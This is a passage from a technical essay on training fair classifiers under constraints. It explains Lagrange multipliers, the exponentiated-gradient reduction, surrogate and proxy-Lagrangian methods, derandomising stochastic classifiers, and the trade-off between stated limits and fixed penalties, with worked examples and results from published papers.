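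The multipliers help justify a choice of tolerance. Slightly loosening one group's limit would reduce the loss considerably if that group's multiplier is large, and not at all if it is zero. When all groups share the same ν, the reduction in loss per unit of extra tolerance is the sum of their multipliers. Stricter limits usually have larger multipliers. In the example, the multiplier rises from 0.2 at a limit of 0.10 to 0.3 at 0.05 and 0.4 at 0. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) relates the size of the multipliers to the difficulty of the requirements, and its guarantee for solutions found through the dual weakens as the multipliers grow.

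A multiplier measures a constraint's effect on training loss, which may have little to do with the harm a mistake does. Its value also depends on how the constraint is written. If the example's limit were written as 5 × gap ≤ 0.25, the solution would be the same but the multiplier would be 0.06. Multipliers for groups with different weights γ_g are therefore not directly comparable until each is multiplied by its group weight, which converts it to loss per unit of deviation.

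Recent work interprets multipliers for single data points in the same way. In "everywhere learning", constraints must hold for each input separately, so every example has its own multiplier. *Learning Samples Importance* (2026) trains a function to predict this multiplier from the example. It proves that, even for examples outside the training set, the prediction approximates how much slightly loosening the example's constraint would improve the optimal objective.

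Some methods use a simpler penalty, but their multipliers no longer measure how much the loss would fall if the limit were loosened slightly. *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that replaces the violation with max(0, violation), so going below the limit brings no further reduction in the penalty. In the example, any multiplier of 0.3 or more then leaves a gap of exactly 0.05, because narrowing it further would raise the loss without reducing the penalty. Setting the multiplier too high does no harm in this case, but an update based on max(0, violation) can never lower it, so a high value may only reflect a violation early in training.

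### Two players

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, treat the Lagrangian L as a zero-sum game. One player chooses the model to minimize L, the loss plus the weighted constraint violations. The other chooses the multipliers to maximize L, which means raising the weight on violated constraints and lowering it on the others. At a saddle point, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. In the example, the saddle point is t = 0.15 and λ = 0.3.

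Treating the problem as a game adds no new mathematics, but it lets us use existing methods from game theory for reaching a saddle point by repeated play. It also separates training the model, which requires gradients or some other training method, from setting the multipliers, which only requires measuring constraint violations.

Training can update the model and the multipliers at different rates. Fioretto and colleagues update the multipliers after each epoch (one pass through the data), without waiting for the model to reach its optimum for the current multipliers. Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck (2020), in *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning*, use the same schedule for constraints that compare each group with the population. They also cap each multiplier at a preset maximum, partly because their method adds random noise to hide individuals' protected attributes, and the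 amount of noise it needs grows with the largest multiplier allowed.

### The exponentiated-gradient reduction

The best-known algorithm built on this game is the exponentiated-gradient reduction of Agarwal and colleagues. It turns constrained training into a series of ordinary training runs on reweighted examples.

They first make the problem convex by allowing stochastic classifiers, which draw one model at random from a set for each decision. Suppose one model has an error rate of 10% and a gap of 0.20, and another has an error rate of 14% and no gap. Using the first for a quarter of decisions and the second for the rest gives an error rate of 13% and a gap of 0.05. Error rates and group rates are averages over the mixture, so L is linear in the mixing probabilities, even if the models are decision trees or neural networks. With a cap B on the sum of the multipliers, L is guaranteed to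 have a saddle point.

In each round, the algorithm finds the model that minimises L for the current multipliers. A single model always attains this minimum, so there is no need to mix models at this step. To find it, the algorithm assigns every training example a penalty for each possible answer and passes the examples to a cost-sensitive learner, which minimises the total penalty instead of the number of mistakes.

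The earlier case of groups A and B, with 400 and 40 truly positive people out of 1,000, shows where these costs come from. Suppose the only non-zero multiplier is λ, on the constraint that B's TPR must not fall too far below the overall TPR. Accepting one more truly positive person from A raises the overall rate by 1/440, which adds λ/440 to L. Accepting one from B also raises the overall rate by 1/440, but it raises B's own rate by 1/40, so it subtracts λ/44 from L. Each mistake adds 1/1,000 to L. Through the constraint, accepting a truly positive person therefore has the same effect on L as 2.27λ more mistakes in A, or 22.7λ fewer in B.

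With λ at 0.1, missing an actual positive counts as 3.27 mistakes in B and 0.77 in A, while a false positive still counts as one. If λ exceeds 0.44, accepting an actual positive from A is penalised more than rejecting one. The learner is then trained with A's actual positives labelled as negatives, which is a clear case of levelling down.

Any learner that accepts weighted examples can do this step without information about the fairness criterion or anyone's group. Group membership affects training only through the weights, so the finished classifier doesn't need it to make predictions unless the developer includes it as an input.

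After each round, the algorithm measures the new model's violations and updates the multipliers. For each constraint k it keeps a running total s_k of step size times violation, and sets

λ_k = B exp(s_k) / (1 + Σ_j exp(s_j))

This update is multiplicative. With a step size of 2, a violation of 0.1 multiplies exp(s_k) by 1.22, and satisfying the constraint by a margin of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.82. The constraints share the budget B, so a rise in one multiplier lowers the others. The 1 in the denominator represents the unused part of the budget. If every constraint is satisfied with a margin, the exponentials shrink and all the multipliers approach zero.

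The algorithm returns the average of all rounds, a stochastic classifier that picks uniformly among the trained models. In the two-model example, the first model has the lower L if λ is below 0.2, and the second if λ is above 0.2, so no single round can produce the right mixture, but the average can. The first model exceeds the limit by 0.15, which pushes λ up, and the second is 0.05 below it, which pulls λ down. λ can stay near 0.2 only if the second model is chosen three times as often as the first, which is the right mixture.

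The algorithm stops once neither player could gain more than a chosen accuracy ε by switching from the average to their best reply. One more call to the learner finds the model player's best reply. The multiplier player's best reply is to put all of B on the most violated constraint, or to set every multiplier to zero if none is violated.

### How fast, and how close to the limit

Agarwal and colleagues prove that after T rounds the possible gain is at most

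B ln(K + 1)/(ηT) + ηρ²B

where K is the number of constraints, η is the step size and ρ is the largest violation any model can have. More rounds shrink the left-hand term but not the right-hand one, so too large a step leaves an error that no amount of averaging removes. The same thing happens with the additive updates in the earlier example. With a step size of 4, the average multiplier is 0.3 and the average gap is 0.05, both correct. But a classifier that picks at random between the two alternating models costs 0.045 on average, twice the necessary loss.

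With a suitable step size, the algorithm needs at most 4ρ²B² ln(K + 1)/ε² rounds, a bound that grows slowly with the number of constraints, K. Going from the 160 inequalities for 80 groups to the 118,096 for ten binary attributes multiplies the bound by only 2.3, although the algorithm must then measure many more violations in each round.

The other factors matter far more. For equalized odds between two groups, with B at 20 and ε at 0.01, the bound is about 140 million training runs. In practice, training is much faster than this bound suggests. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) reports about 10 seconds for constrained logistic regression on a laptop, compared with 2 seconds for the ordinary version. The paper's implementation stops after a maximum number of rounds, so some runs may end before they reach the intended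 accuracy.

The cap B makes convergence possible, but it also limits how firmly the algorithm can enforce a constraint. In the example with cost t², a cap of 0.2 would stop the multiplier short of 0.3 and leave a gap of 0.10, the same result as setting the limit on the gap to 0.10. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) proves a general version for pointwise constraints, in which capping the multipliers is equivalent to relaxing a few of the constraints. It presents this as an advantage when some constraints are too strict to be worth enforcing in full.

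Agarwal and colleagues prove that a classifier trained with the reduction can exceed any limit on the training data by at most (1 + 2ε)/B. Error rates can differ by at most 1 between two models, so breaking a constraint by much more than 1/B would add a penalty larger than any possible reduction in error. With B at 20, the excess can still reach about 0.05, so a gap limited to 0.05 could be as large as about 0.10.

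Cotter and colleagues give a much tighter bound on the excess when some model satisfies every constraint with a margin. Labelling everyone positive does so with a margin equal to the tolerance ν, so the multipliers add up to little more than 1/ν on average, or about 20 for a tolerance of 0.05. With the cap B at 40 and ε at 0.01, their bound is about 0.001, compared with 0.026 for the general bound. It therefore seems sensible to set B well above 1/ν, even though this takes more rounds.

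A developer who wants a single model instead of a random mixture can try a grid of multipliers, train one model for each, and keep the one with the best trade-off. This is practical only when there are very few groups. With two groups, the cost adjustments for one determine those for the other, so demographic parity requires a search along one dimension and equalized odds along two. With four groups, the searches have three and six dimensions, which Agarwal and colleagues considered too computationally demanding.

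### The 2018 experiments and the 2026 extension

Agarwal and colleagues tested the reduction on four datasets covering US incomes, reoffending, bar examination results and Dutch occupations. They used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, with tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1. On test data, the reduction generally matched or beat every alternative they tried. Relabelling examples near the decision boundary often produced models off the Pareto frontier. Reweighting the data produced models on the frontier but often left large gaps. Using separate thresholds for each group brought the gaps statistically close to zero, but sometimes caused more errors than the reduction did at a similar gap.

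Most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, though the Dutch data were the main exception. These results established the approach, but they come from tabular datasets of at most about 60,000 people, divided into two or four groups, so they are weak evidence about neural networks or dozens of intersecting groups.

Boubekraoui and colleagues extended the algorithm to more than two classes and to several fairness criteria at once. With more classes there may be no obvious "positive" one, so they require the classifier to assign each label at the same rate across groups. The algorithm then gives each training example a weight for every class and labels it with the highest-weighted class before passing it to the learner. With two groups and three classes, demographic parity requires 12 inequalities, equalized odds requires 36, and the combined constraint requires all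 48.

Their results on US incomes show why someone might want both criteria. The gaps below are between men and women, averaged over ten test splits:

| Constraint | Gap in positive predictions | Equal-opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.185 | 0.140 | 83.6% |
| Demographic parity | 0.018 | 0.269 | 81.7% |
| Equalized odds | 0.095 | 0.042 | 82.2% |
| Both | 0.077 | 0.119 | 82.9% |

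Demographic parity alone nearly doubled the equal-opportunity gap. The combined constraint lowered both gaps, but the fall from 0.140 to 0.119 is small compared with the variation between splits. Equalized odds alone also lowered both, and reduced the equal-opportunity gap far more, so the case for the combination is not strong here. If groups differ in the share of examples that are actually positive, both criteria can hold exactly only when the true and false positive rates are equal, which makes the classifier useless. The combined constraint therefore makes sense only with a tolerance loose enough to avoid this.

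On the seven datasets with more than two classes, the extended algorithm usually reduced the gaps without much loss of accuracy. For law school data, accuracy rose from 66.6% to 68.8% under equalized odds. But for data on crime rates in US communities, which had the most classes, accuracy fell from 47.4% to 34.3% under demographic parity.

Boubekraoui and colleagues also prove convergence when the learner finds only approximately the best model in each round, as most real learners do. But the learner's error carries over into the final result, and more rounds don't reduce it. With random forests, a competing method that resamples the data outperformed theirs. They suggest that a forest responds in jumps to small changes in the weights, so the multipliers' adjustments act mostly as noise.

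## Constraints on error counts, and training neural networks with them

The exponentiated-gradient reduction requires a complete training run in every round, which takes a lot of computation for a neural network. Adjusting the multipliers while a single network trains takes less. Networks train by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the objective L and then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers L.

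Gradient descent cannot directly enforce a constraint on the true positive rate (TPR), because the rate's gradient is zero almost everywhere. In the A and B example, a tiny change in the parameters shifts everyone's score slightly but almost never moves anyone across the cut-off, so B's TPR stays at 0.65. The multiplier on B's constraint would keep rising, but it would be multiplying a gradient of zero, so the network would train as if the constraint did not exist.

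### Surrogates for a count

The usual remedy is a surrogate, a smoother function that stands in for the count. If the classifier accepts everyone whose score s is above zero, each truly positive person adds 1 to the count when s > 0 and 0 otherwise. A sigmoid surrogate instead adds 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. A hinge surrogate adds min(1, s), so its total never exceeds the true count. A linear surrogate adds the score itself.

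| Score | True count | Sigmoid | Hinge | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0.02 | −4 | −4 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.38 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 4 |

All three have usable gradients, but a model can satisfy the surrogate constraint and still break the real one. Suppose 85% of A's positives score 0.5 and the rest −4, while 65% of B's score 0.5 and the rest −0.5. The average sigmoid is 0.532 for A and 0.537 for B, so the surrogate gap is only 0.005, in B's favour. The real gap is 0.20 in A's favour. The two differ because B's missed positives score just below the threshold, where the sigmoid is still well above zero.

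The hinge has the opposite fault and makes the constraint too strict. Suppose the constraint is a minimum TPR of 0.80, the positives the model finds all score at least 1, and those it misses all score −4. The hinge average reaches 0.80 only when the real TPR is 0.96. The model then far exceeds the required TPR, but it has probably made extra mistakes to do so.

### Which surrogates fail

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) found in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that models could satisfy several published surrogates and still be very unfair. The linear surrogate, essentially the covariance limit of Zafar and colleagues, does not depend on the cut-off. Adding the same number to everyone's score leaves the difference between the group averages unchanged but can greatly change the real gap.

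Linear surrogates also work worse as models become more flexible, which suggests they may work poorly for neural networks. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 people from Adult, a set of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. When the model could learn complicated boundaries, tightening the surrogate limit had no effect on the real gap. A flexible model can change a few people's scores by a large amount, which shifts the group average but moves hardly anyone across the cut-off.

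Another published method uses a pair of surrogates, one always above the real gap and one always below it. The limits on the two surrogates can contradict each other. On a small artificial dataset, no linear classifier satisfied both limits even at a tolerance of 1.13, although a real gap can never exceed 1.

Lohaus and colleagues' own method, SearchFair, adds a crude surrogate for the gap to the loss, multiplied by a coefficient. It then trains a model and measures the real gap by counting the model's decisions. A coefficient of 0 leaves one group ahead, and a coefficient of 1 usually puts the other ahead, so SearchFair repeatedly halves the interval between them to find the coefficient at which the real gap vanishes. On six datasets, it always brought the gap close to zero. The only method to match it was that of Cotter and colleagues, which also uses the real count. SearchFair's guarantee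 requires a strongly convex training objective, so it does not cover neural networks.

It also assumes that some coefficient puts the other group ahead. Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021) prove in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints* that this can fail, because a linear surrogate has no lower limit. Suppose 30% of the favoured group and 10% of the other have some feature, and 4% of all people both have it and are truly positive. Subtracting w from the score of everyone with the feature lowers the surrogate gap by 0.20w. For large w, it raises the usual logarithmic loss by only about 0.04w, since lower scores increase the loss only for people who are truly positive. With a multiplier above 0.2, the multiplied gap falls by more than the loss rises, however large w becomes, so training can keep lowering L without limit while the loss grows.

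On Adult, working in a protective service such as the police sets this threshold at about 0.066. Only 4% of people in the data have such jobs, so accuracy barely changes even when the model's probabilities for them become wildly wrong. In an artificial example, a model with a linear surrogate had 74% accuracy and a gap of 0.03. Bendekgey and Sudderth then added one extreme data point, a positive that the unconstrained model already classified correctly, and accuracy at the same gap fell to 53%.

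Neural networks make this worse because they learn their own features, and can learn one that lowers the surrogate without reducing the real gap much. When Bendekgey and Sudderth trained a network from scratch to recognise smiles in CelebA's celebrity photographs, the linear surrogate failed almost immediately. The problem was milder in networks that started from pre-trained weights.

They recommend surrogates that avoid this problem. One is the sigmoid, which levels off at both ends. Its slope at a score of 4 is about a fourteenth of its slope at zero, so it does little to correct the model's confident mistakes. Another sums a logarithmic function over the favoured group's acceptances and the other group's refusals. This sum is never smaller than the real gap, so keeping it within the limit also keeps the real gap within the limit in that direction, but it makes the predicted probabilities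 worse. A third, which amounts to reweighting the examples, has weaker guarantees but did very well in their experiments.

### When no single model is stable

A neural network's loss is non-convex even with a perfect surrogate, so there may be no pair of choices that both the model player and the multiplier player would keep. Cotter and colleagues illustrate this with a two-parameter model confined to a rectangle. The loss is strictly concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere, and three linear constraints allow only a triangle inside the rectangle. Adding multiples of linear constraints does not change the loss's curvature, so for any multipliers the lowest point of L is at a corner of the rectangle. All four corners break a constraint, so whichever one the model player chooses, the multiplier player has a reason to change the multipliers.

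The same thing happens with one parameter θ between −1 and 1, a loss of 1 − θ², and the constraint that θ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The best permitted values are the two limits, each with a loss of 0.75. But L is always lowest at −1 or 1. If the model player picks 1, the multiplier on the upper limit rises until L is lower at −1. When the model player moves to −1, the multiplier on the lower limit rises until L is lower at 1, and the model player goes back.

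Choosing between −1 and 1 at random solves the problem, but the constraints then hold only on average, because the average of θ is 0. The loss is 0, lower than any single permitted value can achieve. More generally, Cotter and colleagues prove that under mild conditions a stable solution exists if the model player may randomise. The result is a stochastic classifier, as in the exponentiated-gradient reduction.

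It is less clear how often this matters in practice. The documentation for Google Research's *TensorFlow Constrained Optimization (TFCO)* (2019), a library that implements Cotter and colleagues' methods, warns that training may oscillate but adds that users can often ignore the issue. *Cooper* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that simple alternating or simultaneous updates can work in practice, although they may diverge in general games of this kind.

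### The proxy-Lagrangian

Cotter and colleagues address the first obstacle by using a surrogate only for the model player, which needs the gradient of each constraint. The multiplier player needs only each constraint's value, which it can get by counting. They call a surrogate that only one player uses a "proxy", and the resulting pair of objectives the "proxy-Lagrangian".

The loss gets a weight λ₀ of its own alongside the weights λ₁ to λ_m on the m constraints, and all of them add up to one. Let v_k be the real violation of constraint k and ṽ_k its surrogate version. Training then repeats these steps:

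1. The model player takes a batch of examples and moves θ a little way downhill on λ₀ℓ(θ) + Σ_k λ_k ṽ_k(θ).
2. The multiplier player counts the model's actual decisions to estimate each v_k.
3. It shifts the weights to increase Σ_k λ_k v_k, so weight moves towards constraints that the model really breaks. If the model breaks none, weight moves back to the loss.
4. Every so often, the program saves a copy of the model.

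In the earlier hinge example, with a minimum TPR of 0.80, the hinge average is still 0 when the real TPR reaches 0.80, because the missed fifth of positives contribute −4 each. A multiplier player using the hinge would therefore measure a violation of 0.80 and keep raising the weight. One using the count measures no violation and stops raising it. The surrogate still gives the direction of the model's updates, but the count determines when the constraint is met.

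The game is no longer zero-sum because the players now have different objectives. Finding an ordinary equilibrium of such games is computationally hard, so Cotter and colleagues use a weaker condition with two parts. The first is that, in hindsight, the model player could not have done much better by using any one fixed model throughout training. The second is that the multiplier player could not have gained much by following any rule of the form "whenever I put weight on constraint 1, put it on constraint 2 instead". Meeting the second part requires a more complex update than ordinary multipliers do. With four constraints, the algorithm keeps a 5 × 5 matrix, increases its entries multiplicatively in response to violations, and derives the five weights from it.

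The theorem concerns a classifier that draws at random from the models visited during training, with probability proportional to λ₀ at the time. Models from stretches when the constraints held therefore count for more. If the two players fall short of their conditions by ε_θ and ε_λ, and the average of λ₀ is λ̄₀, then:

- the classifier exceeds each real limit by at most ε_λ/λ̄₀ on average;
- its average loss is at most (ε_θ + ε_λ)/λ̄₀ above the lowest loss of any model that satisfies the *surrogate* constraints.

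The second guarantee is weaker than it looks because hinge surrogate constraints are stricter than the real ones, so the comparison leaves out many models that satisfy the real constraints. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is no better than the one for using the surrogate for both players. Their method has more room to find a good model, but the theorem does not show that it will find one.

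Dividing by λ̄₀ can also make the errors much larger. If some model satisfies the surrogate constraints with a margin of 0.05, and losses vary by at most 1, λ̄₀ could be as low as about 0.048, which would multiply the errors by 21.

The theorem also requires that the surrogate violation never be lower than the real one. The hinge meets this condition, but the plain sigmoid does not. The condition also rules out the runaway behaviour that Bendekgey and Sudderth describe, because it prevents the surrogate violation from falling without limit.

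### From a hundred models to three

Training for thousands of steps could leave thousands of models to draw from, which is impractical if each is a neural network. Cotter and colleagues therefore save a manageable number and choose new probabilities for them. For each saved model t, they record its loss ℓ_t and its real violations v_kt, and then solve:

minimise Σ_t p_t ℓ_t, subject to Σ_t p_t v_kt ≤ ε for every constraint k

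The probabilities p_t must be non-negative and add up to one. The allowance ε is the smallest for which a solution exists. This is a linear program, because the losses and violations are now fixed and only the probabilities vary. It always has an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted region, where the number of models with non-zero probability is at most one more than the number of constraints exactly at their limit.

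Four constraints therefore need at most five models. The 80 gerrymandering groups in Subramanian and colleagues' tweets lead to 160 inequalities, but a group cannot be at its upper and lower limits at once, so 81 models are enough. The new mixture also does at least as well on the training data as the one it replaces.

### The Adult experiment

Cotter and colleagues tested the method on Adult with linear models. They set four constraints, for women, men, Black people and white people. Each required the group's TPR to be at least 95% of the overall TPR. They trained for 5,000 steps and saved a model every 50, which gave 100 models to choose from. On the 16,281 people in the test data, the results were:

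| Training | Models | Error | Women | Men | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 102% | 81.6% | 101% |
| Hinge for both players | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 97.5% | 126% | 99.8% |
| Hinge for both, after the linear program | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 99.0% | 111% | 101% |
| Proxy | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |
| Proxy, after the linear program | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |

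The last four columns give each group's TPR as a percentage of the overall TPR. Using the hinge for both players overcorrected badly. The final mixture put Black people's ratio at 111% when the constraints required only 95%, and raised the error by 1.3 percentage points. The constraints had no upper limit, so this counts as a success in the table, but it might have violated a limit on deviations in both directions.

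The proxy method raised the ratio for Black people from 81.6% to 94.9% without measurably increasing error. The ratios for women and Black people were both 95.0% on the training data but fell just short of 95% on the test data. The overcorrected models met the limit for both groups on the test data because they had enough margin to absorb the difference between training and test data, which a model trained to meet the limit exactly does not have.

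This is good evidence for using the real count, but it comes from a single dataset. The models were also linear, with a convex loss and convex surrogates, so the experiment provides little evidence about non-convex training.

### Results with neural networks

Cotter and colleagues' other experiment did use a neural network, to recognise handwritten digits in four differently corrupted datasets. The aim was to minimise the highest of the four error rates. These losses are smooth, so no proxy was needed. Training on all four datasets together gave a highest test error of 1.92%, and the constrained version gave 1.67%. The linear program could have kept several networks but kept only one, so randomisation was unnecessary.

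*Setting Fairness Goals with the TensorFlow Constrained Optimization Library* (Zaldivar, 2020) describes a network that flags toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. The unconstrained network treated terms about sexuality as a sign of toxicity, so it wrongly flagged many harmless comments. Constraining the false positive rates for comments about sexuality, gender identity, religion and race lowered these rates considerably while barely changing accuracy.

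Small groups are difficult to handle because each training step uses only a small batch of data. Only 1.3% of the comments mentioned sexuality, so a batch of 100 would contain one or two such comments on average, and often none. Estimates of the violation would then be very noisy. Zaldivar recommends measuring the constraints on a second dataset with more examples from each group, and using the original data only for the loss.

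*FairALM* reports less favourable results for the proxy method. In it, Lokhande, Akash and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell apart pairs of activities in photographs, such as cooking and driving, while equalising error rates between men and women. On three of the four pairs, the proxy method and an ordinary Lagrangian gave identical results. On the fourth, assembling versus hanging, the proxy method had an error of 14.9% and a gap of 26 percentage points, while the ordinary Lagrangian had an error of 5.0% and a gap of 5.8 points.

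Lokhande and colleagues' own method uses a smooth surrogate throughout and returns one final network. It adds a quadratic term to the Lagrangian that discourages the multiplier from moving far in one step. It reached a gap of zero on all four pairs, but its error for shaving versus moisturising was 20.0%, compared with 12.4% for the other two Lagrangian methods. The datasets were small, so these comparisons may not mean much.

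### Objections to random decisions

If the linear program keeps more than one model, the classifier remains stochastic. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, point out that the same person may then get different answers on different occasions, which conflicts with ordinary ideas of fairness. People can also gain by trying repeatedly, because a classifier that gives the right answer about someone 99% of the time has a 95% chance of getting it wrong at least once in 300 attempts.

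One way to make the decisions deterministic is to replace the random draw with a hash function. The function turns person x's data into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same input. Let f(x) be the total probability of the models that would accept person x. The classifier accepts x if f(x) is at least the hash value. When the data are varied enough, acceptance rates stay close to those of the original mixture.

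But people who differ only slightly get unrelated numbers. If two nearly identical applicants each have an f of 0.5, they receive different decisions about half the time. Wu and colleagues prove that hashing can treat similar people almost as differently as tossing a coin for each of them, even if the original classifier gave them nearly equal chances.

Drawing one random threshold and using it for everyone avoids this. Applicants with an f of 0.50 and 0.52 then get different decisions only if the threshold falls between them, which has a probability of 0.02. But every decision then depends on the same draw. If f were 0.5 for everybody, the classifier would accept either everyone or no one. So group rates that satisfy the constraints on average may violate them once the threshold is drawn.

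Wu and colleagues propose a compromise that uses a special kind of hash function, which usually gives similar people the same number. This approach preserves most of the similarity in treatment and keeps the overall rates close to the original with high probability. Someone still has to decide which people count as similar, and that may be as contentious as choosing the fairness criterion.

*On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) proves limits on how closely any deterministic classifier can imitate a stochastic one, so some loss may be unavoidable. Simpler options are to combine the few remaining models by vote or to keep the best single one. TFCO includes a rule for choosing a single model, which ranks the saved models by loss and by the size of each violation, scores each model by its worst rank, and picks the one with the lowest score. Neither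 option guarantees that the constraints still hold, so the developer has to check the counts again.

### How TFCO handles Subramanian and colleagues' constraints

Subramanian and colleagues write a single Lagrangian with constraints that are not differentiable, and describe training as a zero-sum game between two players. However, they used TFCO, and Zaldivar explains that it converts the problem into a game that is not zero-sum. In the zero-sum game that Subramanian and colleagues describe, the model player would have no gradient for the constraints.

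According to TFCO's documentation, its ready-made functions for rates such as the TPR use the hinge for the model's penalty and the actual count for the constraint by default. The library has an ordinary Lagrangian optimiser and a proxy-Lagrangian one, which Google Research recommends for constraints on rates. Even the ordinary optimiser updates the model using the surrogate if one is available. Subramanian and colleagues do not say which optimiser or surrogate they chose. With the standard functions, though, either optimiser would train the model on the hinge and set the multipliers from actual counts, so "zero-sum" is probably a loose description of what they ran.

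They also treat the models from successive iterations as candidates with different trade-offs, and select one using development data. This gives them a deterministic classifier, but Cotter and colleagues' guarantee covers only the random mixture, not the model they select.

TFCO has fallen out of use as researchers have moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch, a rival software framework. Gallego-Posada and colleagues describe TFCO as no longer actively maintained, and offer the proxy-Lagrangian in their PyTorch library, Cooper.

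## Tuning the strength: a stated limit or a fixed penalty

A developer has to choose several numbers before constrained training can start, while a fixed penalty needs only one, the coefficient on the fairness term. That coefficient can still be hard to find, and the developer can't tell from it how large a gap the finished model will have.

| Setting in constrained training | What it controls | If too low | If too high |
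|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance ν | Largest deviation allowed | Accuracy suffers | Gaps remain |
| Group weight γ_g | How strict ν is for one group | That group's gap can stay large | One person can break the limit |
| Dual step size | How far multipliers move per update | Training ends before the limit holds | Multipliers overshoot and swing |
| Starting multipliers | Weight of the constraints at the outset | Early training ignores fairness | Early training neglects accuracy |
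| Cap on multipliers | Greatest weight a constraint can get | Strict limits go unmet | An impossible constraint can swamp the loss |
| Stopping iteration | Which model the developer keeps | Multipliers have not settled | Computation is wasted |

Only ν and γ_g change which problem the program solves; the other settings affect how well it solves it. This distinction is central to the case for constraints that Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make in *Position*.

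Published values vary a lot. Subramanian and colleagues tried tolerances from 0.0001 to 1 and stopped after 1 to 100 iterations on tweets, or up to 500 on biographies. *FairGrad* (Maheshwari and Perrot, 2022) turns the multipliers into weights on each group's examples and recommends a dual step size of 0.01 for standardised data.

Multipliers usually start at zero. Any other starting value is a guess about the right trade-off, though later updates can correct it. To cap multipliers, Tran and colleagues hold each one at a maximum value, whereas Kliachkin and colleagues reset them all to zero once their combined size reaches 10, which discards the effect of all earlier updates. Recording how often multipliers reach the cap is useful, because a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no model can satisfy its constraint.

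A fixed penalty is the special case in which the dual step size is zero, so the multiplier stays at its starting value, c. The tolerance ν then has no effect. The penalty is c × (deviation − ν), and cν is the same for every model, so it cannot change which model has the lowest total. The size of the gap depends entirely on c, and the developer learns that size only after training.

### A problem that no coefficient solves

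If the loss and the constraints are convex, setting the penalty coefficient to the Lagrange multiplier at the solution gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues use a small example to show that without convexity, there may be no coefficient that does so. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to a limit on sin x. With a limit of 0.5, the best choice is x = 0.52, where the loss is 0.87.

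The penalised objective, cos x + c sin x, is concave, like the loss in Cotter and colleagues' rectangle example, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Any coefficient below 1, including the correct multiplier of 0.58, therefore gives x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. A coefficient above 1 gives x = 0, where sin x is 0, well within the limit, but the loss is 1.

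Ordinary multiplier updates fail here too, because they swing back and forth or get stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues reached the right answer at every limit they tried, but only after adding a damping term to the updates. The example therefore supports damping as much as it counts against penalties. It is hard to know how often real fairness problems have this shape, since checking would require solving the constrained problem first.

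### The cost of finding a coefficient

Ramirez and colleagues' other main experiment is about tuning. They generated 400 points in two equal classes, which a linear classifier can separate almost perfectly. They then required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%, which forces the classifier to make mistakes. They tried the same 20 values, zero and 19 others from 0.0001 to 100, as penalty coefficients and as dual step sizes. Some of the results were:

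| Value | Probability, as coefficient | Accuracy | Probability, as step size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 59.6% | 96.25% |
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 99.75% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.50% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.25% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% |

Fifteen of the 20 step sizes came within one percentage point of the target, but none of the coefficients did. The closest coefficient overshot to 75%, and the model trained with it had a training accuracy of 74%, compared with 84% for the constrained model.

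In nearly all the successful runs the multiplier settled at 1.83, but the grid of coefficients has no value between 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid might well contain a coefficient that works. The experiment shows that a wide range of step sizes is useful but only a narrow range of coefficients. I would not expect a step size of 100 to be as harmless for a neural network, because this task had few data points and no noise from batches.

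A penalty coefficient is also harder to reuse than a step size. It has to suit the units of the loss and of every constraint, not just the optimiser, so a value that works for one model often fails for another.

In another test, Ramirez and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its weights active. Finding a suitable coefficient by repeated halving took seven complete training runs. Training accuracy was above 99.9% at every coefficient, so the poor choices did little visible harm. Updating multipliers lengthened a single run by under 2% for this network and by about 5% for the 400-point task. If the multipliers work at the first attempt, they add far less training time than six extra runs.

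Coefficients are harder to choose when there are many groups, because each constraint may need a different one. A developer can use one shared coefficient instead, but then cannot put more weight on the group that needs it most.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit makes developers more accountable. An auditor can check whether every group's TPR is within 0.05 of the overall rate, and anyone can see if the developer relaxes the limit to 0.10. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. This is a good reason to state a limit, though not necessarily to train with multipliers. A company could publish a limit of 0.05, tune a penalty until the model meets it, and be just as accountable.

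### The case for penalties

With a fixed penalty, the developer minimises a single loss, so existing training code works unchanged, with no multipliers to stabilise or damping to tune. If a few trial runs produce an acceptable model, a more specialised method may not be worth the effort.

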